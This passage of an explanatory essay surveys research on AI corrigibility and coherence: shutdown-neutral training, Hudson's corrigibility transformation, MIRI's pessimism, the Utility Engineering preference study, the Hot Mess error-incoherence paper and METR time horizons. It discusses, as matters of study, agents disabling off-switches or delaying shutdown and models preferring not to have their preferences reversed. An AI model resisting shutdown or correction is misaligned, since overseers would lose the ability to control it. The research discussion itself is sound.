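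- *Neutrality* is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47.
- *Usefulness* is the average, weighted by Pr(l), of the coins the agent expects to collect in a game of length l divided by the most it could expect to collect in that length.

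The agents scored close to the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on usefulness and still perform poorly. Suppose it can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, but its usefulness is perfect because it always collects every coin available in the time it has.

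Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay her taxes because she would rather have the money whether or not she goes to jail. She forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each length of game but ignores that it can choose the length.

The designers intended the agent to ignore that choice, since they worry about agents that delay shutdown to collect more coins. But ignoring it can make the agent much less useful when delaying shutdown is harmless. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a POST-agent delivering medicine has no reason to spend ten minutes charging its battery. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it.

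### Rewarding predictions instead of results

Hudson claims to make a goal corrigible without reducing performance. He first lets the agent reject any request to shut down or change its goal without penalty. The agent then has no reason to sabotage the off-switch, since sabotage has some downside and rejecting the request has none. Next, he rewards each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent rejected every such request, even if it actually accepts some. Finally, he adds a small bonus for accepting requests.

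We can apply this to the agent that could make 10 parts, using a bonus of 0.1:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button and reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the new goal, the agent works and accepts shutdown. It must also be myopic, meaning it tries to maximize only its immediate reward. An agent that cared about later rewards might protect its goal to keep earning them.

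Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding changes as an end in itself. Under a further condition on how the agent's goal affects the world, the resulting agent performs as well as the original agent until someone requests a change. He also notes that interfering with the off-switch must have some downside for the agent, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid interfering.

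The agent seems to give up sensible betting instead. It values a bet that it won't be shut down as if it could refuse to shut down, so it would take that bet at almost any odds. Holtman's agent would do the same, because it plans as if the shutdown button never works. A company using either design should therefore keep the agent from making commitments that turn out badly if someone shuts it down.

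The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 also tested language models that were writing code. When a prompt gave them the new goal, the models accepted shutdown and changes to their goals. Training an agent to pursue this goal may be harder. A reader of *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that the method needs good estimates of each action's long-term value when the agent rejects changes. Developers now usually train language models by adjusting their behavior directly, without such estimates. Getting them might require training the agent for a long time in a setting where it resists correction, which seems feasible only in a simulation.

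### Theory and evidence about corrigibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is very confident that corrigibility will be hard to achieve. In 2025, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* set out to explain why. Its discussion includes a suggestion that MIRI could have admitted to the public that its confidence looks strange and comes from technical intuitions developed in its own research. Readers could doubt that alignment is so difficult and still agree that building superintelligence now would be reckless.

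Critics answered that MIRI's research on corrigibility assumes a very specific kind of rational agent, one that satisfies the VNM axioms and has a particular kind of utility function. One critic compared this to an older mathematical theory that suggested large neural networks would memorize their training data and fail on anything new, although in practice they work well. A defender replied that MIRI's theory of rational agents is the best available and that it predicts disaster.

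Even the best available theory may mispredict how systems behave when they don't fit its assumptions. In Turner's model, for example, an agent that satisfies the axioms can strictly prefer to accept correction only if it cares about something besides its final place. Defenders of MIRI's view therefore need evidence that training tends to produce agents that care mainly about distant results.

Another critic of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complained that pessimists say they predicted it when an AI is hard to steer, but don't become less confident when the cause turns out to be easy to fix. Schlatter's experiment could be an example, since much of the resistance disappeared once the models had clear instructions. Someone who expects a system to stop accepting shutdown as it becomes more capable could answer this complaint by naming a test in advance, such as measuring how much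 of its task score each new model will give up to disable its off-switch after a clear request to leave the switch alone.

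## Measuring coherence in AI systems, and the case for expecting more of it

People who predict that advanced AI will be coherent have to explain what would make it coherent, since a theorem can't change an agent's preferences. Grace argues that an agent that ends up worse off by its own standards has an incentive to change. Incoherent agents remain possible, but this incentive makes them less likely.

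Grace is replying to Shah, who pointed out that any behavior, even a robot's twitching, maximizes some utility function. She answers that inventing such a function doesn't show that the agent has those preferences. She compares two couples sitting in cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

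She also imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes she can't attend. Perhaps the assistant just likes agreeing to things, in which case it did well. But if it wants her to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. If it doesn't make that change, its developers might, or it might lose out to assistants that waste less.

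Grace guesses that such changes will usually make an agent pursue its goals more forcefully, because an agent that stops working against itself will get more of what it wants. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, rather than end up wanting a particular sequence of twitches.

She doesn't know how strong the incentive is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts lists conditions that an agent probably has to meet before it will reform itself:

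- It can detect the inconsistency in its preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become more coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition is not trivial. An agent that has paid three cents to trade in a circle could conclude that its preferences need fixing, or it could reason that it made three good trades and that losing three cents was therefore fine. Grace isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she suspects that many would.

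Developers, too, can make an AI system more coherent, but they may not care about coherence for its own sake. A company whose purchasing agent keeps losing money will fix the agent because the money is the company's.

### Objections to the prediction

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which argument he was criticizing. He agreed that an agent that already cares about something, and probably something simple, has an incentive to become more coherent. But he still did not accept that intelligence alone implies caring about something, and he thought it was questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything. He and Grace largely agreed in the end that the incentive can turn weak goals into strong ones, that it probably doesn't affect a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is for systems in between.

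Ngo had a different worry, that Grace relies on a distinction between an agent's internal preferences and its behavior but then defines a preference as a tendency to behave in certain ways. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor couldn't learn from the theorems what a healthy liver looks like. One reader answered that a points system could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed but thought that anyone designing an artificial liver, or an advanced AI, needs to understand its internal parts.

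Another reader pointed out that an agent may find it easier to block one money pump than to reform its preferences, and that it then has less reason to change anything else. For example, an agent that refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down can keep its preferential gaps without losing money because of them.

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the claim that advanced AI will avoid being exploited. The argument is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, competition will eliminate weaker systems, and AI will help improve its successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should remove them.

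Bales thinks removing cyclic preferences brings less benefit than it seems to. An agent loses by having them only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fall for a fraud, or lose money to an investor who knows more about the stock market.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could have used the effort of making an agent consistent to teach it about the stock market instead. If the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, calculating the expected utility of every option takes an impractical amount of computing. And an AI training its own successor may prefer not to make it consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences might prefer A to C and pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as paying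 for a worse outcome.

Bales also notes that successful organizations can have cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a company board of these three will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X by majority vote. Yet many boards use majority voting and their companies survive.

He concludes that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what it takes to achieve. He finds it more plausible that pressure will lead AI to maximize expected utility in the situations it often meets, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This suggests that testers should look for incoherence in choices an agent rarely faces. An agent that buys computing time every day should have few cycles in its preferences among servers, but it could have plenty among gambles that no one has ever offered it.

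### Asking language models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

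Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs. They began with random pairs, estimated the utilities, and then focused on pairs that seemed close in value and whose outcomes they had rarely compared.

Language models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

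P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers. If the fitted values also predict answers that the computer hasn't seen, a utility function describes the model's choices well.

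| Property | Measure | Result as models get larger or more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | How reliably the model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated | Rises |
| Transitivity | Chance that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle | Falls below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | Share of unseen choices that the fitted utilities predict | Rises |
| Expected utility | Difference between the fitted utility of a lottery and the average utility of its prizes | Shrinks |
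| Acting on utilities | How often the model's answer to an open question is the option with the highest fitted utility | Rises above 60% in the largest models |

The transitivity result is impressive, because a model that answered by tossing coins would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But most of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in value, and it's easy to avoid a cycle among an asteroid impact, a kayak and $500,000. A harder test would use outcomes the model can barely tell apart, like the coffee drinker's lumps of sugar. The tester would then have to repeat each question many times, since a model indifferent among three outcomes and answering at random will also produce cycles.

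Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes satisfies the axiom, even if it picks each half the time. Forcing the model to answer also hides any cases in which it would have said it couldn't compare the outcomes.

### What the lottery tests show

Mazeika and colleagues require only completeness and transitivity for what they call "coherent preferences". They tested expected utility separately, using lotteries with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and uncertain events with no stated odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win.

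For events without stated odds, more capable models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, tended to depart less from expected utility. The correlation was about −0.68, so differences in capability account for less than half of the variation between models.

These tests don't isolate the independence axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure how much more an agent values one outcome than another by asking which gambles it would accept. *Utility Engineering* infers this from how consistently a model picks one outcome over the other. The two measures can disagree. If an agent always chooses to get something tonight rather than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never, its consistency doesn't show how much stronger one preference is than the other. The fitted utilities may therefore mispredict which gambles it would accept, even if it satisfies every axiom.

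Allais's choices would test independence directly. Continuity would need a separate test, such as asking whether a system would accept a risk of a terrible outcome if the risk were small enough.

The same study suggests that a model's preferences can become more orderly at each moment without fitting together better over time. Mazeika and colleagues gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of one to sixty months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and the fit of such curves improved as models got larger. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans, but all the questions compared money now with money later, so they didn't show whether any model would abandon a plan.

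Larger models also chose against futures in which their preferences, particularly their strong ones, had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. They also found that training could change preferences fairly easily. When they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

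Grace predicted that agents would become more coherent, and these results go in that direction, but they give little support to her explanation. Nobody was exploiting language models' inconsistent preferences through trades, so it's hard to see how losses could have made those preferences more coherent. The models may instead have learned from human writing which outcomes people generally consider better. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why the preferences of larger models also resemble one another.

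### Order, wording and forced choices

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Counting these answers as a 50–50 choice made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports this interpretation.

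But the same answers could also reflect a preferential gap. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, that would suggest a gap rather than indifference. Changing the amount to $10,000 or $1,000 can't distinguish the two, because a change that large could produce a preference in either case.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried seven languages, different phrasings of the question, different option labels, typing errors, and long software logs placed before the question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from these versions were highly correlated, so the preferences can't come entirely from the wording. The models could still reverse many preferences between similar outcomes, because consistent rankings of very different outcomes, such as a kayak above an asteroid impact, would keep the correlation high.

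Larger changes to the question can affect a model's answers more. GPT-4o's paired choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model may deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, even the largest models often gave an answer other than the option their paired choices ranked highest.

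A tester who wants to predict what a model will do should use questions that resemble the decisions it will face. An AI purchasing agent, for example, will usually read several offers, write a message and place an order, and its preferences may be less stable then than when it answers test questions with a single letter.

Some researchers look for preferences inside the model, which might help answer Ngo's objection. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity as it read about each outcome. In larger models, the predicted utilities matched the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So these models seem to contain information about how good an outcome is, though this result alone doesn't show that they use it to choose.

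### Whether a model makes the same mistakes each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something else. They run a model on the same task many times and ask how much of its error comes from inconsistency. They use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The paper's abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, uses only the word "incoherence", which makes the measure easier to confuse with a violation of the VNM axioms.

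Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU and questions about AI safety, and they fixed software bugs from SWE-bench. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

They found that:

- Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.
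- This wasn't only because such questions are harder. When they split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.
- Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy.
- Averaging the probabilities from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging ten would leave a tenth of it.

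In another experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. Averaging over repeated attempts would help less with these accidents, because an agent that has deleted a file usually can't undo the deletion and try again.

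### What error-incoherence leaves out

This measure can be misleading. Suppose a model passes a software test in a fraction q of its attempts, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average score is q, so its bias² is (1−q)², its variance is q(1−q), and its error is 1−q. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals q, the pass rate.

A model that passes nine times out of ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that always fails scores 0. If a smaller model never solves a problem and a larger one solves it half the time, error-incoherence on that problem rises from 0 to 0.5. We might reasonably call the larger model unreliable, but it is closer to achieving its goal.

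Over several tests, the measure does add information beyond the pass rate. A model that always passes one test and always fails another scores 0, while a model that passes each half the time scores 0.5. Both pass half the time overall, but only the first model's failures are predictable.

RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model could make almost no errors and still have very high error-incoherence if its few errors were inconsistent. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as highly coherent. The study was inspired by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, for which he asked some people to rank AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A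 reader made a similar complaint about the post, noting that Sohl-Dickstein put a thermostat among the most coherent things.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by the length of the model's reasoning, doesn't settle the conclusion. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but an attempt may be long because something has already gone wrong. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure combines kinds of failure that have different causes and need different fixes.

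A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time may just have learned incorrect chemistry, though Hägele and colleagues contrast incoherence with "systematic misalignment" in a summary on Anthropic's research blog. They also believe that training hadn't given the models meaningfully wrong objectives for these tasks. They worry that if developers did train a model toward the wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate its errors as it became more capable. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often an AI with a bad goal would pursue it consistently.

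A model can do well on this measure and still violate the VNM axioms. A model that always makes the choices described in the Allais paradox has no variance in its answers, but it violates independence. Likewise, a model with cyclic preferences can give the same answers every time while violating transitivity.

An agent's preferences can also satisfy all four axioms when its estimates have high variance. For example, a purchasing agent might rank every lottery over finishing times by expected utility, but give a different answer each time it estimates how long a difficult job will take. To test whether its preferences satisfy the axioms, we would have to tell it the probabilities instead of letting it estimate them.

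When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time, though some of the variation may have been in wording. A forced choice between "A" and "B" might have shown a steady preference, but a claim that a model wants to stay on should also hold up when the model can answer in its own words.

### How long an AI can stay on a task

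METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and a system's time horizon as the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system might spend only ten minutes on a four-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

The time horizon is relevant to Ngo's sense of coherence, in which an agent loses coherence when it forgets what it is doing. A system that regularly loses track of its work will fail long tasks. But a system can also fail them because it doesn't know enough or makes one bad mistake early on, so a short horizon doesn't show that memory is the problem. We could test persistence itself by giving the system a long job made up of steps it can easily do one at a time, interrupting it, and seeing whether it returns to the job.

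An AI's horizon can grow while its error-incoherence rises. If an AI goes from failing every eight-hour task to completing each one half the time, its horizon grows to eight hours, and its error-incoherence on those tasks, scored as pass or fail, rises from 0 to 0.5.

Neither change is evidence about the axioms, because the person who sets a task decides what counts as success, and the system never has to rank one lottery against another. An agent can also satisfy every axiom and still fail a task because it lacks the skill or prefers to do something else.

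### A short protocol

Suppose a company is about to let a language model buy its computing time and wants to know whether the model is coherent. It could proceed as follows:

1. *Fix the outcomes.* Before asking anything, the company decides whether the outcomes are only finishing times or also include the price and the effect on other teams' jobs.
2. *Vary the wording and order.* The company asks about each pair in both orders and several wordings, and sometimes allows the model to say that it has no preference. If the answer depends on the order, the company makes one option slightly better, to tell indifference from a preferential gap.
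3. *Include lotteries.* The company states the odds and finds a pair of lotteries between which the model has a clear preference. It then adds the same chance of never finishing to both and asks again. A reliable reversal violates independence.
4. *Repeat over time.* The company asks the same questions in new sessions, on later days and in the middle of real jobs. It also records the model's plan at the start of a job and checks whether the model carries it out. Answers that scatter at random suggest noise, while answers that shift steadily suggest that the model's preferences have changed.
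5. *Report each sense separately.* The company gives separate results for transitivity, independence, accuracy of predictions, consistency between attempts, persistence and willingness to stop.

The model might rank finishing times without any cycles, reverse one in five of its choices between lotteries, and abandon half its plans by the evening. A single average coherence score would hide that the company can trust the model's simple choices but needs to supervise its long jobs.
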